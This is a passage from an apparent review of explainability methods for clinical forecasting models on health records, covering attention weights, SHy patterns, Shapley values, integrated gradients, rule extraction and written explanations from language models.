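Here Δt is the time between the visit with the code and the visit to be forecast. S maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the starting influence θ_c and the rate of change μ_c. Suppose breathlessness has θ = 2 and μ = 0.03 per day, and chronic kidney disease has θ = 1 and μ = 0.001. After 30 days, breathlessness still has a weight of 0.75. After a year its weight is almost zero, while kidney disease still has a weight of 0.65. A doctor can check such curves against medical knowledge without looking at any particular patient.

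Unlike attention weights, these weights don't have to sum to one, so a patient whose only records are old and minor can have low weights throughout. Bai and colleagues tested Timeline on the Medicare claims of 161,366 older patients with breast cancer and report that it was more accurate than earlier recurrent models and that its curves agreed with medical knowledge. But the curve shows only how much of a diagnosis enters another recurrent network, which can still amplify or discard it.

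### Do attention weights explain anything?

The explanations from all three models rely on the assumption that a large weight marks something important to the forecast. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption for models that process text, and cited RETAIN among the papers that make it. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

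Two of Jain and Wallace's tasks used hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. In one, the model determined whether a summary carried the code for diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. They ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each word's input and one based on how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement for diabetes was between 0.40 and 0.45.

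To check whether different weights would change the prediction, they replaced the weights and left the rest of the trained model fixed. They first shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the original model put a high weight on "waste", while the alternative put it on "was" and produced the same prediction. Diabetes was a partial exception. Changing the weights did change the prediction for patients with the disease, probably because a few words in the summary reveal the diagnosis, but it usually had little effect for patients without it.

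In the study, the agreement for diabetes was low when a recurrent network had mixed the words together before the attention step. When the attention step worked on unmixed words, agreement with the first of the two importance measures rose from about 0.4 to 0.75. RETAIN weights unmixed visits and Dipole weights mixed ones, so the objection should apply more strongly to Dipole. This is an inference from text to visits, though, and the diabetes summaries averaged 1,858 words, while a patient with three visits leaves far less room for alternative weights.

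Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but rejected the conclusion drawn from the replaced weights. Their main objection was that a model computes its attention weights with parts trained together with the rest of the model, while Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without using those parts. Jain and Wallace had therefore not found another model that would produce the alternative weights. Even if another set of weights fits the same prediction, the original set can still be *an* explanation without being the only one.

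They also ran four tests of their own, again including the two MIMIC-III tasks. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of cases found. A perfect model has an F1 of 1.

- They forced the model to weight all words equally. For diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention was doing some work. For sorting news articles it hardly changed, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention cannot explain a model that doesn't need it.
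- They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied considerably between runs.
- They gave the weights to a simpler model that handles each word in isolation. Its F1 for diabetes was 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore carried real information about which words matter.
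- They trained complete models to give the same predictions with different weights. This succeeded for diabetes without any loss of accuracy, although the weights did not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found. When the simpler model used weights from such a model, its F1 dropped to 0.503. The anaemia task was an exception, where the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

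Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation one wants. A plausible explanation gives a sensible reason for the prediction, while a faithful one gives the reason that actually produced it. They consider attention useful for plausible explanations but concede that the alternative weights should worry anyone who wants one true account of the model.

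Doctors who want to trace a forecast to the patient's history need a faithful explanation, one that shows what the model actually used. A plausible explanation is dangerous if the forecast came from something else, because it makes an unfounded forecast look sound. Retraining is also a practical problem, because a hospital that retrains its model on newer data could get the same forecast for a patient with a different visit highlighted, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

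*Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, a review of explanation methods for cancer records, still describes the reliability of attention weights as debated. The shift from recurrent networks to transformers, described in *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning and Machine Learning Applications*, makes the question harder because transformers mix events over several layers of attention. RETAIN and Timeline nevertheless remain standard comparisons, for example in *Integrating Electronic Health Records and Large Language Models*.

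It makes sense to test each model's attention weights separately. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter but also tests the weights of its own model, which predicts which laws apply to a court case. The test deletes the highest-weighted sentences and recomputes the prediction. Researchers can do the same with visits and diagnoses.

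### SHy: a forecast made from small patterns

*Self-Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks for Diagnosis Prediction* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection to attention weights, which is that scoring every past diagnosis produces an explanation as long as the record itself and in the same form for every patient. Their model, SHy, instead extracts several "temporal phenotypes", small patterns of diagnoses across the patient's visits, and makes the forecast from those.

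SHy starts from a table of codes and visits like the one for the invented patient. Yu and colleagues treat this table as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of points. Each point is a diagnosis, and each link is a visit that joins all the diagnoses recorded that day. An ordinary network joins points only in pairs, so it would not show that three or more conditions occurred together. It would also need a table of every code against every other code for each patient. With the 4,880 codes in their MIMIC-III data, that table would have almost 24 million cells, compared with 14,640 for a hypergraph with three visits.

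The next step, called message passing, adapts the embedding of each diagnosis to the patient. SHy averages the embeddings of the diagnoses in each visit to get a visit embedding. It then updates each diagnosis by adding the embeddings of all visits where it appears and passing the result through a small trained layer. It runs both steps twice. For the invented patient, the first round brings information about diabetes into the embedding of kidney disease, because both appear in visit 2. The second round adds information about hypertension, which shares visit 1 with diabetes. As a result, kidney disease has a different embedding in this patient than in someone with no other conditions.

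After adding a few diagnoses that the record may have missed, SHy uses five extractors in parallel to find patterns. Each extractor computes a probability of keeping each diagnosis at each visit, then turns these probabilities into a mask of values close to 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax trick, a standard technique for making near yes-or-no choices while still letting training adjust the probabilities. Applying each mask to the table leaves one pattern.

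A recurrent network with its own attention over visits then summarises each pattern, and SHy computes a separate forecast from each summary. The final forecast is their weighted average:

forecast = α_1 × forecast_1 + … + α_5 × forecast_5

Suppose SHy found two patterns in the invented patient's visits. The first runs from diabetes at visit 1 to kidney disease at visit 2, has a weight of 0.6 and gives heart failure a score of 0.30. The second consists of hypertension at visit 1 and breathlessness at visit 3, has a weight of 0.4 and gives heart failure a score of 0.20. The final score is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.26. A doctor who knows that the kidney diagnosis was a mistake can delete it from the first pattern and rerun the last steps. If the first pattern's score falls to 0.10 and the weights stay the same, the final score is 0.14, though SHy would actually recompute the weights too.

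Four terms in the training objective shape these patterns:

- The prediction term penalises wrong forecasts.
- The fidelity term penalises patterns from which a second network cannot reconstruct the original record.
- The distinctness term penalises overlap between patterns at the same visit. It also pushes each pattern towards a single diagnosis per visit, which keeps the explanation short.
- The last term keeps the weights of the five patterns from becoming nearly equal or from concentrating on one pattern.

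The fidelity term rewards patterns that preserve the record, whether or not the preserved parts affect the forecast, so it does not measure faithfulness despite its name.

SHy's patterns reflect its calculation more closely than Dipole's visit weights reflect Dipole's, but they don't show everything that affects the forecast. SHy does the message passing before it extracts the patterns, so each diagnosis in a pattern carries information about its neighbours. Hypertension can affect the forecast through the embedding of kidney disease even if no pattern contains hypertension. For the same reason, deleting a diagnosis from a pattern doesn't remove all the information about it.

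Yu and colleagues report that SHy reached a Recall@20 of 38.3% on MIMIC-III, compared with 29.6% for RETAIN and 29.7% for Dipole. The strongest competitor, a recurrent network that accounts for time gaps and has 11 times more parameters than SHy, reached 37.4%. On the larger MIMIC-IV dataset, SHy scored 42.7% with the explanation terms and 43.4% when trained for prediction alone.

### Scoring the explanations

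Yu and colleagues compared explanations using a faithfulness score. They removed each unit of the explanation from the input in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. A unit is a pattern for SHy and a diagnosis for RETAIN. The score is the Pearson correlation between the units' weights and these changes, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose three patterns have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If removing them changes the prediction by 0.10, 0.08 and 0.01, the correlation between the weights and the changes is 0.88. If the changes are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.01, the correlation is about −0.06, and the weights don't show which patterns drove the forecast.

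These are the results on MIMIC-III:

| Model | Faithfulness | Diagnoses per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 0.19 | 17.7 |
| Timeline | 0.25 | 17.7 |
| Dipole | 0.30 | none (weights visits only) |
| SHy | 0.59 | 10.2 |
| SHy without the fidelity term | 0.52 | 11.1 |
| SHy without the distinctness term | 0.11 | 98.0 |
| SHy without the term on pattern weights | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| SHy trained for prediction alone | 0.08 | 103.6 |

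RETAIN's low score supports the objection to attention weights, here with diagnoses rather than words. It also fits the worked example above, in which deleting a code changed the weights on everything else. SHy's explanations are shorter and, by this measure, more faithful. Their brevity also suits what most clinicians told Brown and colleagues they wanted.

The bottom row shows SHy trained for prediction alone. This version has the same architecture and forecasts just as well, but its five patterns are nearly identical and together contain about six times as many diagnoses as the record. Building an explanation into a model is therefore not enough to make the explanation informative. SHy's explanations are informative mostly because of the extra training terms.

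The variant with the highest score in the table, 0.74, failed to give useful explanations. Yu and colleagues found that for most patients it put all the weight on one pattern and left the other four empty. For these patients, only removing the full pattern changes the prediction, so the weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) line up perfectly with the changes and the correlation is exactly 1. The overall score was lower presumably because some patients had more than one pattern.

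A model could exploit this further by putting the entire record into one pattern, which would get a perfect score but give the doctor no useful information. The score measures whether the weights rank the units correctly, so it is meaningful only when there are several units to rank. Yu and colleagues added the term on pattern weights to prevent this, and they list better measures of explanation quality as future work.

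Even without a collapse, the comparison favours SHy. Its final forecast is a weighted average of the patterns' forecasts, so removing a pattern with a large weight tends to change the result more, almost by construction. SHy also ranks only five patterns, while RETAIN ranks about 18 diagnoses, many of which barely affect the forecast. The score does not test whether SHy's patterns contain the right diagnoses or visits.

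Dipole's score is even harder to interpret because the histories in MIMIC-III are short. Patients had an average of 2.66 visits and a minimum of two, so at least a third had only one past visit. A correlation needs at least two points, and with exactly two it can only be 1 or −1. If Yu and colleagues computed the score patient by patient, as their remarks on unstable correlations suggest, Dipole's 0.30 is weak evidence of how it handles a long record.

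The short histories also limit what the patterns can show. Five patterns with about ten diagnoses in total average about two each, and for many patients both diagnoses in a pattern must come from the same visit. SHy doesn't use visit dates either, so a pattern can show that one diagnosis followed another but not whether a month or five years passed between them.

### One patient and one edit

Yu and colleagues illustrate SHy with a 53-year-old woman who had three past visits. SHy correctly predicted seven of the nine diagnoses at her next visit. The seven included a urinary tract infection, although she had no earlier record of urinary problems, and acidosis, which was also new to her record. A program that only repeated old diagnoses would have missed both. SHy also predicted diabetes, which staff did not code at the next visit. Yu and colleagues defend this forecast on the grounds that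 diabetes is chronic and the patient had recently been diagnosed with liver cirrhosis, which affects how the body responds to insulin.

The pattern with the largest weight showed pneumonia at all three visits. The others centred on diabetes and hormonal problems, complications of pneumonia with heart failure, liver damage, and joint disease linked to the immune system. Yu and colleagues explain the urinary infection through the diabetes and heart failure patterns, since diabetes and poor oxygen supply make such an infection more likely. Their explanation is medically plausible, but they wrote it knowing the outcome. SHy also offers more direct evidence, because it computes a separate forecast from each pattern. Multiplying each pattern's score for urinary infection by the pattern's weight would show how much it contributed to the forecast.

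A clinician then noticed that SHy's patterns all left out corticoadrenal insufficiency at the third visit. In this condition, the adrenal glands produce too few hormones. The clinician reasoned that the patient's rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease, could be a cause, and added the condition at that visit to the joint disease pattern. With the edited pattern, SHy correctly predicted the condition for the next visit.

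The edit shows that a clinician can change the forecast by changing a pattern. RETAIN offers no comparable control, because its contributions are a result of the calculation, not an input to it. But the diagnosis was apparently already in the record for visit 3, and SHy had dropped it while shortening the explanation. If so, the clinician corrected SHy's omission and added no new knowledge about the patient. The forecast then repeated a diagnosis from the previous visit, which is the easiest kind of forecast to get right.

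A single successful edit also isn't enough to tell whether editing helps on average, because clinicians might add conditions that never appear or delete ones that matter. To test this, researchers would have to let clinicians edit the patterns of many patients without seeing the next visit, then compare the accuracy of the forecasts with and without the edits.

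## Explaining a finished model from the outside

RETAIN and SHy restrict how a model computes its forecast so that a doctor can follow part of the calculation. Many researchers prefer to train whichever model forecasts best and explain it afterwards with a separate method. They argue that patients benefit most from accurate forecasts, and that the separate method can still show which past diagnoses mattered. For example, *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* presents one such method, SHAP, as a way for clinicians to evaluate what contributes to a deep model's forecasts.

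The argument for explaining a finished model from the outside is strongest where built-in explanations make a model much less accurate. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) trained BERT-LER, a transformer, on about half of a collection of 75 million patient records, then used it to forecast which adults with controlled asthma would lose control of it within a year. BERT-LER reached an AUC of 0.682, compared with 0.593 for RETAIN, which has built-in explanations. Some of this gap probably comes from BERT-LER's much larger training data, but XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, also beat RETAIN with 0.647. The loss of accuracy depends on the design, however, and on MIMIC-IV, SHy's explanation terms lowered its recall by less than one point.

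Separate methods also have a practical advantage, which is that a hospital can apply them to a model it already uses without retraining it.

### Dividing a forecast among past diagnoses

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in game theory as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are entries in the table of codes by visits, and the winnings are the predicted risk.

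Suppose a model gives the invented patient a 27% risk of heart failure. To keep the example small, leave four of the six recorded codes in place and remove only the kidney disease from visit 2, the breathlessness from visit 3, or both:

| Kidney disease at visit 2 | Breathlessness at visit 3 | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 0 | 1 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% |

Kidney disease adds 6 points if it enters the record before breathlessness and 13 points if it enters afterwards. Its Shapley value is the average, 9.5 points. Breathlessness adds 4 or 11 points, so its value is 7.5. The two values add up to 17, which is the full rise from 10% to 27%. With more entries, the formula averages over every possible order:

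φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of entries, S ranges over every set of entries without *i*, and f(S) is the forecast when only the entries in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the entries in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

Together, the two codes raise the risk by 7 points more than the sum of their separate effects. Shapley values split these 7 points equally between the codes, so the doctor sees 9.5 and 7.5 but can't tell that the combination mattered. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of entries, since six entries give 64 versions of the record and 60 give more than a billion billion. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of versions or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

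Integrated gradients avoids these combinations. It moves gradually from a blank baseline input to the patient's real input and adds up how strongly the forecast responds to each entry along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

F is the model, x is the patient's input, x′ is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the way from x′ to x. The four risks in the table fit the function F = 0.10 + 0.06k + 0.04b + 0.07kb, where k stands for kidney disease and b for breathlessness. The slope for kidney disease is 0.06 + 0.07b, which averages 0.095 as b rises from 0 to 1, so kidney disease again gets 9.5 points. The same calculation gives breathlessness 7.5. The two methods agree on this simple function but usually differ on a real network.

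Integrated gradients follows a path from a baseline input to the patient's actual record. If the path ran through the diagnosis codes themselves, the patient would have half a kidney diagnosis at the midpoint. Du and colleagues make intermediate steps possible by using the codes' embeddings instead, with all zeros as the baseline, and adding up the results for each code. The intermediate points still don't match any record the model could have seen in training. Du and colleagues chose integrated gradients over SHAP because the number of steps doesn't have to grow with the length of the record.

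A third kind of attribution, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the forecast's score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total the same. Chaturvedi, Rashid and colleagues (2023) applied it to a model that uses medical concepts extracted from doctors' notes, in *Sequential Representation of Sparse Heterogeneous Data for Diabetes Risk Prediction*. It highlighted prediabetes for one patient, and advanced kidney disease and unemployment for another. They also found that the extraction software often mistook "DM2", meaning type 2 diabetes, for myotonic dystrophy type 2, a muscle disease, so an attribution can correctly identify what the model used and still show the doctor the wrong disease.

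*Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting the Mortality* (2023) compared SHAP with physicians' judgement. The model forecast death within 30 days for patients in Taiwan who had a cardiac arrest in hospital. Eight physicians rated the diagnoses of 402 patients, both for single visits and for visits taken together with earlier ones. SHAP and the physicians had the same top five diagnoses: respiratory failure, sepsis, pneumonia, shock and acute kidney injury. But for single visits, urinary tract infection ranked sixth by SHAP and 365th by the physicians' ratings.

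That discrepancy is hard to interpret. The study ranked each code by how much more often it appeared in high-scoring visits than in low-scoring ones. A urinary infection could therefore rank high because the model relied on it, or just because it often accompanied pneumonia or respiratory failure. The agreement on the top five shows that physicians find the explanations plausible, but not that the explanations reflect what the model relied on.

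### Changing the record and running the model again

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the record that takes the forecast across a threshold. For a patient above the threshold, the result is the record x′ closest to the real record x with f(x′) below the threshold. Suppose the alert threshold for heart failure is 20%. Deleting the kidney code lowers the invented patient's risk to 14%, and deleting the breathlessness code lowers it to 16%. Each deletion changes a single entry, so there is no obvious reason for the search to show the doctor one rather than the other.

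Real records offer many more possible changes. With SHy's vocabulary, a patient with three visits has 14,640 entries that a search could switch on or off, and about 107 million pairs of entries. Many of these changes make no medical sense, such as deleting a lifelong condition from one visit but not from the next. A counterfactual also shows only what the model would forecast if nobody had coded the kidney disease, not what would happen if the patient's kidneys were healthy.

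*CarePre* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2018) lets physicians choose which events to add, delete or edit in a patient's history and see how the forecast changes. The system extends RETAIN to several diseases and displays the history as a timeline. Two senior physicians in China who helped shape the design said they often didn't have time to review a patient's full history and were afraid of making mistakes. The team evaluated CarePre mainly through case studies and interviews with senior physicians, so there is little evidence on whether it improves decisions.

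Doctors can also use CarePre to compare treatment plans. This is riskier than using it to examine a forecast because the model, like RETAIN, can't separate a drug's effect from the reasons doctors prescribe it.

### Doctor XAI: a rule from similar patients

Rule extraction looks for if-then rules that give nearly the same answers as a complex model. A few rules can't reproduce a neural network for every patient, but they may come close for a group of similar patients. In *Doctor XAI*, Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020) used this idea to explain, one patient at a time, the forecasts of Doctor AI, the recurrent network from the first section. Their method uses only Doctor AI's inputs and outputs. In *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023) repeated the technical tests on MIMIC-IV, built a display for clinicians,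 tested it with healthcare providers and redesigned it.

It starts by finding patients with similar histories. The ICD arranges diagnoses in a tree, from broad chapters down to specific conditions, and Doctor XAI measures how similar two codes are by where their branches meet:

similarity = 2d(L, R) / [d(c_1, L) + d(c_2, L) + 2d(L, R)]

R is the root of the tree, L is the lowest point shared by the codes c_1 and c_2, and d counts the steps between two points. Acidosis (276.2) and hyposmolality (276.1) both concern the balance of the body's fluids. They are directly under category 276, which is three steps below the root, so their similarity is 6 / (1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. Two codes whose branches meet only at the root have a similarity of 0.

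Doctor XAI then measures the distance between two visits as the smallest total penalty for turning one into the other. The penalty for swapping two codes is 1 minus their similarity, so 0.25 for acidosis and hyposmolality, and the penalty for adding or deleting a code is 1. To compare whole histories, it lines up similar visits, even if one patient had more visits than the other. The most successful version keeps the 10 closest patients.

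Next, it makes altered copies of those patients by masking related conditions. It picks a code at random and deletes every code in the same category from all of the patient's visits. If it picks acidosis, for example, it also deletes hyposmolality. Masking whole categories reduces the number of possible combinations of deletions. One example patient has seven different codes, which allow 128 combinations, but the three categories they belong to allow only eight. Masking this way also prevents a closely related code from remaining in the record and providing much the same information.

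Doctor XAI alters the records of the similar patients rather than those of the patient whose forecast it is explaining, because altered copies of one patient might all get the same forecast and leave the tree nothing to separate. Doctor AI then makes a forecast for every altered patient. These forecasts become the labels that the tree, a simpler model, has to reproduce. They don't need to be medically correct at this stage.

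The simpler model is a decision tree, which sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. It needs one number per condition, so Doctor XAI compresses the visits into a score:

score = Σ 1 / 2^(n − i + 1), over every visit *i* that contains the code

With n = 3 visits, the last visit counts 0.5, the one before it 0.25 and the first 0.125. The invented patient gets these scores:

| | Visit 1 (0.125) | Visit 2 (0.25) | Visit 3 (0.5) | Score |
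|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Hypertension | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Breathlessness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Heart failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pattern of visits has its own score, so the scores preserve the order of visits. They don't record the time between visits, because 0.25 means "the visit before last" whether that was a month or five years ago. The scores also favour the latest visit so heavily that a code recorded only at that visit scores higher than one recorded at every earlier visit but missing from the latest.

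Finally, Doctor XAI extracts the patient's path through the tree. For the invented patient, the path might be "kidney disease above 0.2 and breathlessness above 0.4, therefore heart failure".

### What the wording leaves out

Few doctors could interpret a threshold on such a score, so Panigutti and colleagues translate the rules into sentences. In their example, Doctor AI forecasts a heart attack for a patient with an earlier coronary angioplasty, narrowed coronary arteries and no record of nerve damage from diabetes. In the original rule, the last condition is a score for nerve damage of at most 0.34375.

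The translation first rounds each threshold to the nearest of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) in the direction that makes the condition easier to meet. For example, "at most 0.34375" becomes "below 0.5", which is displayed as "not diagnosed in the last visit".

The invented patient's diabetes score of 0.375 fails the original condition but meets the reworded one, because nobody coded diabetes at visit 3. For a patient with three visits, the original condition excludes anyone who had the diagnosis at the last visit or at both earlier visits. The rewording drops the part about repetition, which a doctor tracing a forecast through past visits would want to know about.

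The sentence is still true of the patient it was written for, because anyone who meets the stricter condition also meets the looser one. But it misleads a doctor who uses it to judge which changes to the patient's history would alter the forecast.

The display shows each diagnosis as a dot in a grid of conditions and visits. Relevant diagnoses are blue and other diagnoses are grey. Yellow dots mark absent conditions that would have changed the forecast if they had been in the patient's history. RETAIN can't show these, because it gives contributions only to codes that are present. But absent conditions can be confusing. In the example, the absence of nerve damage counts towards a forecast of heart attack, although diabetes itself raises the risk of heart disease. The rule may correctly describe how Doctor AI separates this patient from similar ones but make little medical sense.

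### How closely the tree follows the model

Panigutti and colleagues measured fidelity, the agreement between the tree's forecasts and Doctor AI's on altered patients that they had kept out of the tree's training. Fidelity is an F1 score. They tested 1,000 patients with common heart conditions and compared Doctor XAI with a version that ignores the ICD hierarchy. That version finds similar patients by counting shared codes and changes each condition's score at random, independently of the others. With 10 similar patients, the average results were:

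| Tree trained on | Without the hierarchy | With the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| The similar patients themselves | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Altered copies of them | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Both the hierarchy and the altered copies helped. With 30 similar patients, the figures for altered copies fell to 0.77 and 0.86, presumably because one small tree could no longer cover such a varied group. The comparison may overstate the hierarchy's benefit, because the two versions create different altered patients, and deleting whole categories may produce forecasts that are easier for a tree to copy.

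A second measure, called hit, compares the tree's forecast with Doctor AI's for the actual patient. In the 2020 tests, Panigutti and colleagues reported hits of 1.00 with the hierarchy and 0.99 without it. But hit measures agreement across all 272 possible condition groups, and Doctor AI forecasts only 10 of them. A tree that forecast none of those 10 would still score 0.96, so the fidelity figures are more informative.

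Even perfect fidelity would show only that the tree and Doctor AI make the same predictions, not that they base them on the same diagnoses. If kidney disease and high blood pressure usually occur together among the similar patients, the tree could use one while Doctor AI uses the other.

The 2020 tests also weaken the case for explaining a complex model at all. On MIMIC-III, Doctor AI's Recall@10 was 35.0%, while a simple list of each patient's most frequent earlier diagnoses reached 38.3%. Doctor AI did better on longer lists, but the explanations covered its top 10. Panigutti and colleagues said good forecasts were not their goal, which is fair for a test of an explanation method. But a hospital would have no reason to use a model that needs a separate explanation if a simple list from the chart did better.

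### Clinical concepts in place of single codes

Doctors often think in broader terms than single codes, such as "infection" or "damage from a drug". In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) test whether a recurrent network uses such concepts. They collect stretches of patients' records in which a concept is present and matched stretches in which it is absent, then feed both into the network and save its internal numbers. A simple classifier finds the direction, v_C, that best separates the two groups. The influence of the concept is the change in the forecast when the internal state *a* moves slightly in that direction:

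influence = ∇h(a) · v_C

Here *h* is the part of the network that turns the internal state into a forecast. In artificial data with two concepts, only one of which determined the outcome, the influence of the irrelevant concept stayed near zero. The influence of the relevant concept became positive when that concept appeared in the data.

Mincu and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with concepts such as the use of painkillers that can harm the kidneys. Another concept was the patient's sex, which the model did not receive as an input. Shapley values and integrated gradients score only inputs, so they could not show directly whether the model had inferred a patient's sex from other data. *INTERVenE* (2026) instead converts a hospital record into named clinical concepts before a transformer processes it, then scores those concepts.

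### Transformers trained on whole records

Researchers have recently applied these methods to transformers trained on very large collections of records. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-term health study. The model forecasts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses, age, sex, weight, smoking and drinking.

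For one participant, SHAP attributed a 19-fold increase in the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer to a series of digestive diagnoses. A doctor could check this kind of link to the patient's history. But the forecast was made immediately before the cancer was diagnosed, so some of the digestive diagnoses may have been early signs of the cancer or part of the process of finding it.

SHAP also showed how long a diagnosis affects the forecast. Cancer raised the predicted death rate for years, while the effect of septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, faded quickly. A conventional survival analysis of the same data gave similar results, which suggests that Delphi-2M had learned a real pattern. But the model's input contains only the first record of each disease, so no attribution method can show how repeated visits for the same condition affect its forecasts.

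Shmatko and colleagues found that some of the influences on Delphi-2M's forecasts came from how the UK Biobank collects its data. Hospital records were not available for every participant and period. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, in people who already had another hospital diagnosis. An attribution could correctly show that an old hospital diagnosis raised the forecast for septicaemia, but a doctor couldn't tell whether the earlier disease mattered or only the availability of hospital data. Shmatko and colleagues also warn against treating the influences as causes that a doctor could act on.

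In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) look for such recording effects inside a smaller model inspired by Delphi-2M. They use a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each of the model's internal vectors as a mixture of a few components from a large learned set. Their catalogue describes 7,712 components, including some that track recording artefacts. A component that responds to acid reflux may seem to represent gastritis as well, because many reflux patients also have gastritis. Antal and colleagues therefore count only the gastritis in excess of what is usual among reflux patients. When they repeated the decomposition three times on the same model, 53% of the components with enough data appeared in at least two runs. The catalogue is better suited to developers checking a model than to a doctor treating one patient.

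The explanations of BERT-LER mostly matched medical knowledge. For loss of asthma control, integrated gradients ranked asthma severity, frequent use of rescue inhalers and obesity among the main factors. Du and colleagues attribute the high rank of another factor, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), to its overlap with asthma, but their study was supposed to exclude patients with evidence of COPD before the forecast. The high rank may point to a problem with the data that is easy to overlook because the explanation makes medical sense.

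Laboratory tests raise a similar problem, because doctors order some of them mainly for very ill patients. When Du and colleagues removed the test results but kept the record that each test took place, the AUC fell only from 0.682 to 0.676. They acknowledge that they checked the attributions only against medical knowledge and did not formally test whether the attributions were faithful to the model.

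*Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents ETHOS, a model that simulates many possible futures for a hospital patient. If 27 of 100 simulated futures include a transfer to intensive care, the predicted risk is 27%. To explain the current risk, the researchers restart the simulation from earlier points in the record and plot the results as a curve, rather than dividing the forecast into shares. The intensive-care staff in Pittsburgh had asked for much the same thing, the predicted risk over time.

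In one example, the combined risk of death, intensive care or a long stay rose from 0.41 to 0.56 when a lactate test appeared in the record, then fell back once the result was in. The model had apparently learned that the test itself is a sign of concern. Later, the code for inserting a breathing tube raised the risk of intensive care to almost 1, which would be of little use to the doctor who inserted the tube. Small steps in the curve may be noise. With 100 simulations, chance alone typically moves an estimated risk near 0.5 by about 5 percentage points in either direction.

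Such a curve credits each event only with the change that occurs when it enters the record. In the Shapley example, adding the codes in date order would credit the kidney disease with 6 points and the breathlessness with 11, whereas their Shapley values are 9.5 and 7.5. An old diagnosis that matters mainly because of what happened later will therefore look less important on the curve.

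## Written explanations that cite the record

An attribution can show a doctor that the kidney disease at visit 2 added 9.5 points to the invented patient's risk of heart failure, but not how kidney disease affects the heart. A written explanation can identify the disease and explain the connection: "The patient developed chronic kidney disease last year, which strains the heart, and is now short of breath." Researchers who work with language models argue that this kind of explanation, which cites evidence in the record and explains how it bears on the forecast, serves clinicians best. Written explanations can also draw on doctors' notes, which contain much of the detail that diagnosis codes leave out.

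The main weakness of written explanations is that a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any forecast, even if that reason played no part in the forecast. The text can influence the forecast only if the system writes it before making the forecast.

### Giving each piece of evidence its own risk

An early system of this kind made the text the only route from the record to the forecast. McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, wanted to help clinicians who miss a diagnosis because the relevant information is buried in long, repetitive notes. Their system estimates the risk of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) for intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III. It works in four steps:

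1. A language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, reads each past note and answers whether it contains evidence for a condition or risk factor on a list.
2. If the answer is yes, the model writes a short snippet describing the evidence.
3. A smaller model, ClinicalBERT, converts each snippet into a list of numbers, from which the system computes a score for each condition.
4. The system averages the scores, adds a baseline and converts the total into a risk.

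In symbols, with E snippets:

risk = σ(b + (1/E) Σ w · f(e_j))

Here f(e_j) is the list of numbers for snippet *j*, and w holds the trained weights for the condition. The baseline, b, reflects how common the condition is in the training data. Since the score for a snippet doesn't depend on the other snippets, the system can also show the risk it would give on that snippet alone, σ(b + w · f(e_j)). For the invented patient, with a baseline risk of 10%, the result might look like this:

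| Snippet | Score | Risk from this snippet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease, under treatment | 1.5 | 33% |
| Short of breath when climbing stairs | 1.2 | 27% |
| Normal heart tracing last month | −0.3 | 8% |

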